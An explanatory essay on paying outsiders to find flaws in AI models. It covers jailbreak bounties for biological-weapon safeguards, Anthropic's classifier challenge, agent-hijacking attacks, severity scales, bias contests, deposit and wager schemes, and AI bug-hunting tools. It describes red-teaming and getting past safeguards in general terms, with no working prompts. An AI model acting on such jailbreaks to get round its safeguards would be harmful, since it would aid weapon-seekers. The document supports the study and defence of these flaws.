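Unlike most software, an AI model may answer the same question differently each time, so one bad answer proves little. Someone who got a model to reveal credit card details once but could not repeat it would not qualify for a bounty that Anthropic opened in 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Developers also update models without users noticing, so a flaw may be impossible to reproduce a few days after someone finds it.

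The harm an AI model's answer does depends on what people could already find elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool would have been a powerful weapon. Finding it today would give attackers nothing new, because every security scanner detects it.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than bugs in ordinary software. A programmer can correct the line of code that causes a bug, but a model's behaviour comes from patterns it learned in training, and after one harmful request is blocked, many similar ones may still work. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes OpenAI's view that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

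### What the rules have to settle

The sponsor of a bounty first has to define which behaviour counts as a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition suits a reporting form, which should miss as little as possible, but it is too loose for a bounty because a finder and a sponsor can easily disagree about what an implicit policy forbids.

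The rules also need a test that others can repeat. OpenAI's biology bounties pay for a "universal jailbreak", a single prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required the prompt to work on all ten questions in a new conversation without setting off the moderation system.

Under OpenAI (2026), an attack that hijacks another person's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. Checking this takes more than a few attempts. A judge who runs each attack ten times and requires five successes will wrongly reject 17% of attacks that work 60% of the time and wrongly accept 37% of attacks that work 40% of the time. With 100 runs, both error rates drop below 3%. The threshold also excludes some harmful flaws. An attack that works once in 100 attempts would not qualify, but criminals who tried it a million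 times would hijack 10,000 agents.

A bounty sponsor needs a severity scale. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. The scores determine a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down a finding, though the developer may still choose the scores.

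Someone has to decide how a reported jailbreak rates on the scale, and the finder and the developer may disagree. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such judgments can have large consequences. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, wrote that one researcher's bypass had contributed to Fable 5's withdrawal from all customers worldwide. When the model returned in July, Anthropic said that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for jailbreaks, and that the industry had no consistent way to assess them, according to Quartz (2026).

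Someone other than the developer can judge reported flaws. Longpre and colleagues describe a 2024 testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants submitted statistical evidence of flaws in a model and an independent panel handled disputes.

### Contests to find bias

In 2021 Twitter ran what it billed as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. Users had complained that the software that cropped pictures for previews favoured white faces over Black ones. On 30 July Twitter opened a one-week contest to find other harms, with $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Twitter gave entrants the model and the code.

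About 30 people or teams entered Twitter's competition to find bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and five won prizes. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Arab News' *Twitter competition reveals bias in image-cropping algorithm* (2021). 9to5Mac reported that other entrants found it favoured Latin script over Arabic and lighter-skinned emoji over darker ones. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) also describes biases against elderly and disabled people.

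Twitter had started to show pictures uncropped in May, before the contest, according to its own account in Machine Learning Times, so the contest did not bring about the main remedy. The contest was also fairly safe for Twitter, which had already made that change and published an analysis of the software's bias. Critics pointed out that the algorithms that chose users' posts and advertisements mattered far more and remained closed.

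Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for similar programmes up to late 2024 and found five, all American. Twitter was the only company that had held such a contest on its own AI tool. The US Defense Department offered $24,000 in 2024 for finding biases in an openly available language model. The winner, security specialist Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

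Rumman Chowdhury, whose team had run Twitter's contest, led the non-profit Humane Intelligence when it started a series of contests in May 2024. The first offered $9,900 for work on false, biased or misleading answers. Beginners wrote prompts that produced such answers, while advanced entrants built a program to predict which prompts would do so. In the next two contests, entrants built tools to detect extremist images and to choose sites for planting trees. These tools may be useful, but building them does not check a developer's claims about its model.

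Judging bias is difficult because people disagree about which harms matter most. Twitter's judges gave more points to harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harm to small groups, such as transgender people.

Kucenko and colleagues also describe a scheme by Globus-Harris and others that makes the judging almost automatic. A finder has to identify a group for which the model does badly and supply a better model for that group. The sponsor tests both models on data the finder has never seen, and pays according to the size of the group and the improvement. Suppose the group is 5% of users, and the finder's model cuts the group's error rate from 40% to 25%. The overall error rate then falls by 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 percentage points. At $10,000 per point, the finder earns $7,500. If the overall error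 rate started at 20%, the sponsor could never pay more than $200,000 in total.

The scheme still pays less for errors that affect small groups, and it needs data with known right answers. It also cannot detect a bias that is also present in the test data.

### Prizes for getting past safeguards

Developers have offered much larger prizes for universal jailbreaks, especially ones that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons:

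| Programme | Opened | Test | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | August 2024 | A set number of harmful questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, public challenge | February 2025 | Eight levels | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, second safety bounty | May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of an unreleased safeguard | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology bounty | August 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 |
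| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology bounty | April 2026 | Five questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, ongoing biology bounty | July 2026 | OpenAI's preset biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

Apart from the February 2025 challenge, the developers chose who could take part. Anthropic said in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* that starting with invited researchers would help it refine the process and respond quickly.

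The February challenge tested a new system of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. In one week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The testing was cheap for Anthropic, because the prizes came to about $162 per participant and nearly all participants won no money.

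HackerOne says Anthropic learned from the findings which parts of its defences to re-examine. In May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for defeating an updated version of the classifiers before its release. It then moved the participants to another programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI has run private biology bounties for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize from the GPT-5 bounty but halved the number of questions. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. It did not say in that announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

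A separate OpenAI programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened to the public on 25 March 2026. It pays for reports of attacks that hijack AI agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its account controls. It does not cover jailbreaks. By then, OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded reports of 409 flaws since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the security programme's top reward to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the prize for a universal biology jailbreak.

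Google and Microsoft have each run AI bounties since 2023. Google's covers model theft and some attacks that feed a model malicious instructions, but not complaints about a model's content, which Google sends to other channels. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI flaws and revised its AI rules more often than any other company in Piao and colleagues' sample.

### False answers seldom qualify

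Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. More than a third had no public channel for reporting any kind of security flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how many companies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
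| Malicious instructions in a model's input | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False answers ("hallucinations") | 1 | 6 |

Companies commonly excluded AI flaws from their bounties because the behaviour was normal for a model, had no demonstrable impact or could not be reproduced reliably. Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason not to pay someone for making a chatbot swear, but a weaker one if the user wants help with a weapon, because the harm would fall on others.

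The exclusions cover many of the problems that occur in practice. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures come largely from the news media, which probably give misinformation more attention than less visible security breaches.

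A bounty could cover false answers if it paid for disproving a claimed error rate rather than for finding single mistakes. In the earlier example, the developer says that its model gets 2% of medical questions wrong. If that is true, the model should make about 20 mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. A finder who documented 60 could rule out bad luck, and independent doctors could check the answers. The developer would first have to publish a precise claim, including the kind of questions it covers.

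### Who judges and who may publish

As with ordinary bug bounties, the company being checked usually both judges the findings and pays for them. The OpenAI entries below are based on its announcements, which leave out some of the bounties' terms.

| Programme | Who sets the scope | Who judges | May finders publish? | Safe harbour? | Do false or biased answers qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter contest (2021) | Twitter | Four judges | Yes, after a set time | Little need, as Twitter supplied the model | Biased results |
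| Humane Intelligence, first contest (2024) | Humane Intelligence | Its staff | Unclear | Little need, as entrants received datasets | Both |
| Anthropic, security bounty (May 2026 terms) | Anthropic | Anthropic | After Anthropic's written confirmation | Yes, if Anthropic finds good faith | No |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Only case by case, if there is a direct path to harm and a specific fix |
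| OpenAI, biology bounty (July 2026) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Finders sign a confidentiality agreement | Not stated | No |

Developers have a serious reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since publishing one gives it to people who want to misuse it. On Anthropic's scale, a public technique gets the highest score for discoverability. Anthropic says in its bounty terms that it supports finders' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

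A software company can usually fix a bug within weeks, after which the finder can publish safely. But if nobody knows how to remove a model flaw completely, the finder may have to wait indefinitely. Developers could still publish how many people tried to defeat a safeguard, how many succeeded and how long the repairs took. 0DIN published a similar figure when it announced that, by its own count, it already held 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5.

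Developers use bounties as evidence of safety. Anthropic, for example, lists its bounty among the measures that satisfy its own standard for safeguards on more capable models. As with software, a lack of reported flaws is weak evidence unless outsiders know how many skilled people looked for them.

Testers who work without an invitation also risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argues that rules against misusing models also deter honest testers, who fear bans and lawsuits. It proposes that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith research from both. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI in Piao and colleagues' sample contain some kind of safe harbour. Anthropic's covers legal action but does not mention account bans, and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. It is unclear whether it covers testing for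 jailbreaks, which Anthropic's programme excludes.

### One report for many developers

The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but whoever finds it normally has to report it to each company separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) argued for a shared reporting system, and FLARE-AI is an attempt to build one. Its case for outside testers is that they outnumber a developer's staff, have a wider range of expertise and do not depend on the developer for income.

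Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many researchers did not know which one to use. The team found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI lets someone who finds a flaw fill in one form, with six required fields, and choose which developers, public databases and security agencies receive it. The system does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. It makes reporting easier but pays no rewards for finding flaws.

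### Money from outside

Researchers have suggested other sources of money for years. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether governments, charities or donors could offer bounties where developers were unwilling or unable to. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for finding bias and safety problems. The Defense Department's contest shows that a government can pay people to find flaws in a model it did not make.

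Private firms also run some programmes. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). However, Kucenko and colleagues warn that bounty platforms depend on developers as customers, so they may suppress findings or favour developers.

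A pooled fund could weaken that dependence. Suppose ten developers each paid $500,000 a year in advance, and an independent panel set the scope and decided claims. A developer that persuaded the panel to reject a $50,000 claim would save no money, because the $50,000 would stay in the fund. It would still want to avoid the embarrassment of a confirmed flaw, so the developers should not appoint the panel.

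The fund would have trouble getting access before release. Anthropic let invited testers attack its safeguards at that stage, when it could still change the safeguards without putting the public at risk. An outside fund could test only what the public can use, unless developers agreed to give it the same access or a law required them to.

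## Deposits, bonds and wagers on the truth of AI answers

A developer that runs a bounty decides which flaws count and what to pay for them. A deposit reduces that control, because the developer puts up the money before anyone has found a mistake. Anyone who thinks an answer is false can dispute it within a set time, usually by posting a deposit too. An adjudicator decides who is right, and the loser pays. If nobody objects in time, the answer stands and the developer gets its money back.

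A system called UMA already works this way for Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections. After an event, someone proposes the outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disputes the proposal must post the same amount, and has between two hours and two days to do so, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

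### How much cheating a deposit allows

Suppose a firm sells legal research written by AI and promises that every case it cites exists. The firm saves *g* = $10 per answer if it doesn't confirm the citations, but for simplicity, suppose the answer then always includes an invented case. If someone proves that the case is invented, the firm has to confirm the citations after all, so it loses the $10 it saved and a deposit of *D* = $90. An outside checker spends *c* = $2 looking up the cases and earns *R* = $40 for proving an error.

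If the firm never cheated, nobody would bother to check, and cheating would then be safe. If it always cheated, everyone would check, and cheating would lose money. The stable result is a mixture in which neither side can do better by changing its habits. If the firm cheats on a share *x* of its answers and checkers examine a share *y*, then

*x* × *R* = *c*, so *x* = *c* ÷ *R*

(1 − *y*) × *g* = *y* × *D*, so *y* = *g* ÷ (*g* + *D*)

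Here the firm cheats on 5% of its answers and checkers examine 10%, so 4.5% of all answers contain an invented case that nobody catches.

The formula for how often the firm cheats does not include the size of the deposit. If the deposit rose to $990 and the reward stayed at $40, the firm would still cheat 5% of the time. Checkers would examine only 1% of answers, because fewer checks are needed to deter the firm when it has more to lose, and slightly more false answers would get through. Raising the reward to $400 would cut cheating to 0.5%. A larger deposit therefore helps mainly by paying for a larger reward. The reward has to be smaller than the deposit, or the firm could have a friend challenge its false answers and get all its money back.

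### When the errors are honest

A deposit gives the firm a reason to be careful, but it cannot deter mistakes the firm doesn't know it is making. Suppose the firm confirms every citation and one answer in 10,000 is still wrong. At $2 a check, an outsider spends $20,000 on average to find one error, so *R* must be at least $20,000. If only one answer in a million were wrong, *R* would have to be at least $2 million.

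This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, first caused trouble in cryptocurrencies. The computers that maintain a cryptocurrency's records compete for rewards. They are also supposed to check each other's entries without pay, but a computer that stops to check may fall behind. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame this dilemma for an incident that temporarily disrupted Bitcoin in July 2015.

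Rewards do not make complete checking cheaper. If checking an answer costs $2 and one answer in 10,000 is wrong, a checker needs $20,000 per error found to break even, which is what it would cost to hire someone to check all 10,000. The cost falls only if checkers examine a sample or know which answers are more likely to be wrong. If one in 100 answers about old local court rulings were wrong, a checker who knew this would need a reward of only $200 per error.

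Polymarket can more easily make checking worthwhile. If every disputed proposal there had been false, about one proposal in 100 would have been false. A checker who spent $4 on each proposal would then need a reward of $400 per false one to break even, well below the $750 bond. People who have bet on the event also have their own money to protect.

### Planting errors on purpose

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, a system for people who want strangers to run a computation for them. It rewards others for finding errors in the results, because someone paid just for checking can collect the money without looking. A reward for finding errors attracts nobody if errors are very rare, so Truebit deliberately plants some.

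Whoever runs the computation prepares a correct answer and an incorrect one and commits to both without revealing them. A random draw then determines which to submit, and about one task in 1,000 gets the incorrect one. Checkers learn the result of the draw only after they have decided whether to object. A checker who reports a planted error wins a large prize, and the customer receives the correct answer. If a check costs $2, the prize needs to be about $2,000 to cover the cost of checking, however rare real errors are.

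Customers pay for these prizes through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000% of the cost of the computation. A $1 task would therefore cost between $6 and $51. The tax is high partly because more than one person may check each task, and because checkers may want extra pay for work that usually earns nothing. The customer also has to wait until the period for objections ends.

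The prizes create a new weakness. An attacker can check tasks honestly until she finds a planted error, then report it under a hundred names. Truebit halves each winner's prize for every additional report, so the prize almost vanishes. Honest checkers may leave because the work no longer pays, and the attacker can then submit a false answer she wants accepted. Teutsch and Reitwießner's defence, which works only if honest checkers stay, is for them to keep choosing tasks at random. With an average of five honest checkers per task, at least one would examine the false answer more than 99% of the time.

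*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the prizes and giving the same task to several people, each of whom must submit an answer. This removes the lottery, but the customer has to pay for the work several times.

Planting errors in AI answers would be harder, because a planted error has to resemble a real one. If the legal research firm planted cases with implausible names, checkers would learn to spot the names and could collect the prizes while missing a real case that the model misdescribed.

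### Proving that the right model ran

A provider could also cheat by charging for a large model and running a small one. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this if at least one provider is honest. The customer sends the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if their results match.

If they disagree, a referee finds the first point where their records of the computation differ, much as Alice and Bob narrowed their dispute to a single record. In a dispute over training, the referee finds the first training step that differs, then the first operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

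This works only if honest providers get exactly the same result. Computers round numbers, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of chip. Even with a second provider, the total computation is less than ten times that of running the model once, while a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much.

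If all the providers collude, the customer may accept a false result. The second provider also needs a copy of the model, and a developer that keeps its model secret would be reluctant to supply one.

Verde shows that a provider ran the stated model, but not that the model's answer is true. If the model outputs "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, every honest provider will report that answer and there will be nothing to dispute. A deposit on the truth of an answer needs an adjudicator who can check the answer against facts outside the computation.

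### Letting token holders decide

When someone disputes an outcome on Polymarket, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote on it. Holders who have staked more get more votes, and they may have bet on the outcome themselves.

In March 2025 Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, in a market with about $7 million in trading. Someone proposed "Yes" as the outcome although the two countries had not reached an agreement. Another user challenged this, but token holders voted to uphold it. A large token holder cast many of the "Yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the result went against its users'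 expectations but refused to refund them.

A $750 bond is small compared with what someone can earn from a false outcome. Once the true outcome is clear, losing bets sell for almost nothing. Someone who bought a million of them at one cent each and then swung the vote would turn $10,000 into $1 million. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,029 disputed markets and estimated that in 24 of them, the possible gain from a false result was larger than the stake needed to control the vote.

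UMA takes part of the losing voters' stakes, but this does not punish a corrupt majority. Liu and colleagues propose adding a second, trusted reviewer who could confiscate the stakes of anyone who voted for a false outcome. Voters would have to put enough at risk to make cheating unprofitable. If a false outcome could earn $1.3 million and it takes 65% of the stake to win, voters would have to stake $2 million in total.

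Paying these voters to examine the evidence would be cheap. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, $480, which one forfeited bond would cover, was enough for 99% of the markets that voters' stakes could secure, even when checking the outcome cost each voter an average of $4. However, every question in the simulations has a clear answer.

Many disputes are about what the question means. People traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the token holders decided this was not a suit. Later that year the holders had to vote on whether Polymarket's own US platform had launched, because it had opened only to a small group of testers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

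Careful wording may prevent some of these disputes, but probably not all. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) showed AI models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model identified the disputed markets with 57% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Wen and colleagues think disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting news reports. Polymarket can clarify its rules while a market is running, and Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators. By contrast, a person who types a question into a chatbot writes no rules for deciding whether the answer is true.

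### Mike Lindell's $5 million challenge

Written rules can also cause trouble. In 2021 Mike Lindell, then chief executive of the US pillow company MyPillow, said he had data showing that China had interfered in the 2020 presidential election. Another of his companies, Lindell Management, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that it was "not valid data from the November Election", as quoted in *What's in a Contract?*.

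Robert Zeidman, a software engineer who had voted for Donald Trump twice, was the only person to submit a claim. He testified that some files seemed to contain random numbers and letters and that another held a flow chart of how elections work, according to ABA Journal's *MyPillow founder must pay man $5M in 'Prove Mike Wrong' challenge*. The contest's judges rejected his 15-page report. Three arbitrators, including one appointed by Lindell, then unanimously decided that he had won, and a federal court confirmed the award in February 2024.

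An appeals court overturned the arbitrators' decision in July 2025 without deciding whether the data were valid. The arbitrators had reasoned that real election data would include packet captures, which are records of internet traffic. The contest rules never mentioned packet captures, and the arbitrators had agreed that the rules were unambiguous. Global Arbitration News' *Eighth Circuit Overturns Irrational Arbitration Decision* (2025) explains that Minnesota law required them to rely on the wording alone when the rules were unambiguous.

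The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026. That August, five years after the contest, the district court sent the dispute back to the original arbitrators, so Zeidman had to argue his case again. The court did so because the arbitrators could reasonably interpret the wording in more than one way, according to Law & Crime's *Judge gives engineer one more shot to 'Prove Mike Wrong'*.

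Zeidman had strong evidence and an adjudicator that Lindell could not control, but the rules did not specify what would count as proof. Such gaps help a sponsor that wants to avoid paying. If the rules had required each file to contain packet captures from November 2020, a technician could have settled most of the case in a day.

### A wager on the origin of Covid

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project for weighing evidence with probabilities. He has offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that Covid escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student who thought Covid came from an animal market, accepted the bet. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes the debate that followed.

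Each man staked $100,000, and they jointly chose two judges with scientific training. The judges received $5,000 each for about 100 hours of work. After three long sessions, both judges ruled for Miller.

Miller had expected each judge to have an 80% chance of siding with him. If the judges decided independently, he would win both 64% of the time and lose both 4% of the time. If nobody collected after a split verdict, his expected winnings would be (0.64 − 0.04) × $100,000, or $60,000. But two judges who watch the same debate may well make the same mistake. If they always agreed, his expected winnings would be the same, but his chance of losing the bet would rise from 4% to 20%. The stake was a large part of his savings, so few people in his position would accept the bet.

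Miller called the debate an experiment in making money from debunking, which normally pays much worse than spreading false claims. The debate didn't persuade Wilf, whose project became more confident that Covid had escaped from a laboratory. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argues that he used cautious probabilities while Miller used extreme ones, and that the judges gave the extreme ones too much weight. The judges said they had not relied mainly on such calculations.

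The two judges decided who got the money, but a scientific question can't be resolved that way. Even agreeing on judges can be difficult. When the article appeared, Wilf had spent a year trying to arrange a similar bet over vaccines with the entrepreneur Steve Kirsch.

### Warranties and insurance

A customer can also protect itself against wrong AI answers with an insurance policy or a warranty from the provider. Both pay people who suffer a loss, so they give outsiders little reason to look for errors. The table describes typical forms.

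| Arrangement | Who is covered | Who investigates | Does an outsider gain by proving a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit open to challenge | Nobody, unless the rules also compensate users | Any challenger, then an adjudicator | Yes |
| Provider's warranty | The customer | The customer, then the provider | No |
| Customer's own insurance | The customer | The insurer, after a claim | No |
| Provider's liability insurance | The provider, when someone claims compensation | The claimant's lawyers and the insurer | Only an outsider who was harmed |

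A warranty also has the free-rider problem. Suppose the legal research firm promises each of 10,000 customers a $50 refund if more than 2% of its answers contain a false citation. Testing the answers would cost thousands of dollars, so no customer would do it for $50.

An insurer has more reason to investigate because it covers many customers. Before selling policies, it wants to know how often the model fails so that it can set the price, and it could pay outsiders to test the model. After selling them, it may prefer that customers never hear of a newly discovered fault, since they may file claims, unless a warning would prevent larger losses.

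Insurers' statements that a model is reliable deserve some scepticism, because they also advertise the policy. They are better evidence than a developer's statements if the insurer would lose money by being wrong. But the insurer loses money only when it pays claims, which can be far rarer than errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers in a year, users notice 50 of them, and only two users can prove a loss that the policy covers. The insurer sets its premium to cover two claims, so a low premium is weak evidence about the other 998 answers.

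### Which answers a deposit could cover

Deposits are most promising where a cheap test exists and both sides accept its result:

| Test of truth | Example of an AI answer | What a deposit scheme would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and agreed | "8,051 is 83 times 97" | A program that multiplies the numbers |
| Agreed but expensive | "This new type of beam will carry ten tonnes" | A reward large enough to pay for building and loading one |
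| Agreed but slow | "This company will go bankrupt within a year" | A deposit that stays locked up for a year |
| Cheap, but people disagree about the words | "Zelensky wore a suit" | A definition written before the answer |
| Expensive and disputed | "Covid came from an animal market" | Judges whom both sides trust |

Advice such as "you should take the job" fits none of these rows, because even someone who knew all the facts could disagree with it.

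Legal citations belong in the first row if the only question is whether a case exists. Judging whether the case supports the firm's argument requires experts, who may disagree. A firm could therefore put down a deposit guaranteeing that the cases it cites exist and still give bad legal advice.

Even a cheap test doesn't solve the verifier's dilemma, but putting the deposit behind an error rate instead of each answer can reduce the problem. Suppose the firm claims no more than one false citation in 10,000 answers, and agrees to forfeit $100,000 if a random sample of 5,000 answers contains three or more. Checking the sample costs $10,000. If the claim is true, the firm has at most a 1.4% chance of losing the deposit. If its real error rate is one in 1,000, the chance is 88%.

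If ten challengers each drew a sample, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of them would beat an honest firm by luck. Requiring a second sample to confirm the first would cut this to about 0.2% and still catch the worse firm 77% of the time. The challengers would also need access to the answers. Clients' legal questions are confidential, so the firm and the challengers would have to agree in advance on a set of test questions, or let an independent party draw the sample from the firm's records.

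## When AI systems do the checking

In the legal research example, an outsider spent $2 looking up the cases in each answer. If an AI tool did the same job for two cents and the reward stayed at $40, the share of answers on which the firm cheats would fall from 5% to 0.05%. The reward needed to make honest mistakes worth looking for would also fall, from $20,000 to $200 if one answer in 10,000 is wrong.

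This assumes that the tool detects every invented case. If it missed one kind, such as rulings from courts that don't publish their records online, the firm could invent those without being caught, however cheap the check was.

### AI tools as bounty hunters

Finding security flaws in software already takes much less effort than it used to. XBOW, a company whose AI system attacks websites to find such flaws, entered the system on the bounty platform HackerOne, where it competed with thousands of people. XBOW reports that the system ranked first in the US and then, in August 2025, first worldwide (XBOW, 2025).

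XBOW independently checks the flaws its AI model reports. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker uses a website to run code in a visitor's browser. When the model reports such a flaw, an ordinary program opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, advises against trusting language models that report a vulnerability, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Staff also reviewed the reports before sending them, as HackerOne's rules required.

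The system's accuracy is harder to judge. XBOW says the programmes' owners confirmed every submission. NYU puts the number of vulnerabilities at 285, while TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard* mentions more than 1,000 reports, and the two figures may refer to different things. The ranking also doesn't show whether the search made money, because it leaves out what XBOW spent.

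The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, provides better figures on cost. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 37% of the planted flaws in the 2024 semifinal and 86% in the final a year later, at an average of about $152 per task. The 86% appears to be 54 flaws out of 63, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 known flaws, which would make the share 77%.

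DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But a successful task could be a repair or an assessment of someone else's report as well as a discovery, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. The systems spent $359,000 in the final on computing and AI models, which can be divided in several ways:

| What counts as a result | Number | Cost of each |
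|---|---|---|
| Any successful task | About 2,400 | $152 |
| A distinct flaw, planted or real | 72 | About $5,000 |
| A distinct flaw that nobody had planted | 18 | About $20,000 |

The last row is harsh, because the contest was mainly about the planted flaws. The middle row is the fairest comparison with a bounty, and $5,000 is still less than half of what Google paid per report at its cloud event. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems, but the teams have since released their tools as open-source software, so a volunteer can now use a kind of tool that only a funded team could have built in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the tools are much cheaper to run than Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model known for finding security flaws.

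Competition will reduce the profit hunters make from easier searching, as in Landes and Posner's model. If everyone can run the same tool on the same website, the first person to run it collects the prize and the rest send duplicates, which the sponsor still has to sort. The curl project found in 2026 that even good AI-assisted reports can arrive faster than a small team can handle them.

### Looking for errors in scientific papers

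A 2024 paper warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen tools. It calculated a safe daily dose by multiplying 7,000 nanograms per kilogram by a body weight of 60 kilograms, but gave the result as 42,000 nanograms instead of 420,000. The Black Spatula Project, named after this mistake, uses AI models to search other papers for similar errors. YesNoError, which has its own cryptocurrency, also scans papers in bulk.

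The number of papers an AI tool flags is a poor measure of its value, because many alleged errors are not as easy to confirm as a wrong multiplication. Suppose a tool scans 10,000 papers, 500 of which contain a serious error. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, it flags 400 papers correctly and 950 wrongly, so about 70% of its flags are false.

Such a tool could still be useful to someone who checks its flags before publishing them. If a person charges 1,000 francs to examine a paper, as ERROR's reviewers can, examining the 1,350 flagged papers costs 3,375 francs per error found, compared with 20,000 francs for examining all 10,000. But a project that posted every flag automatically would publish false accusations about 950 sound papers, and some of their authors might sue.

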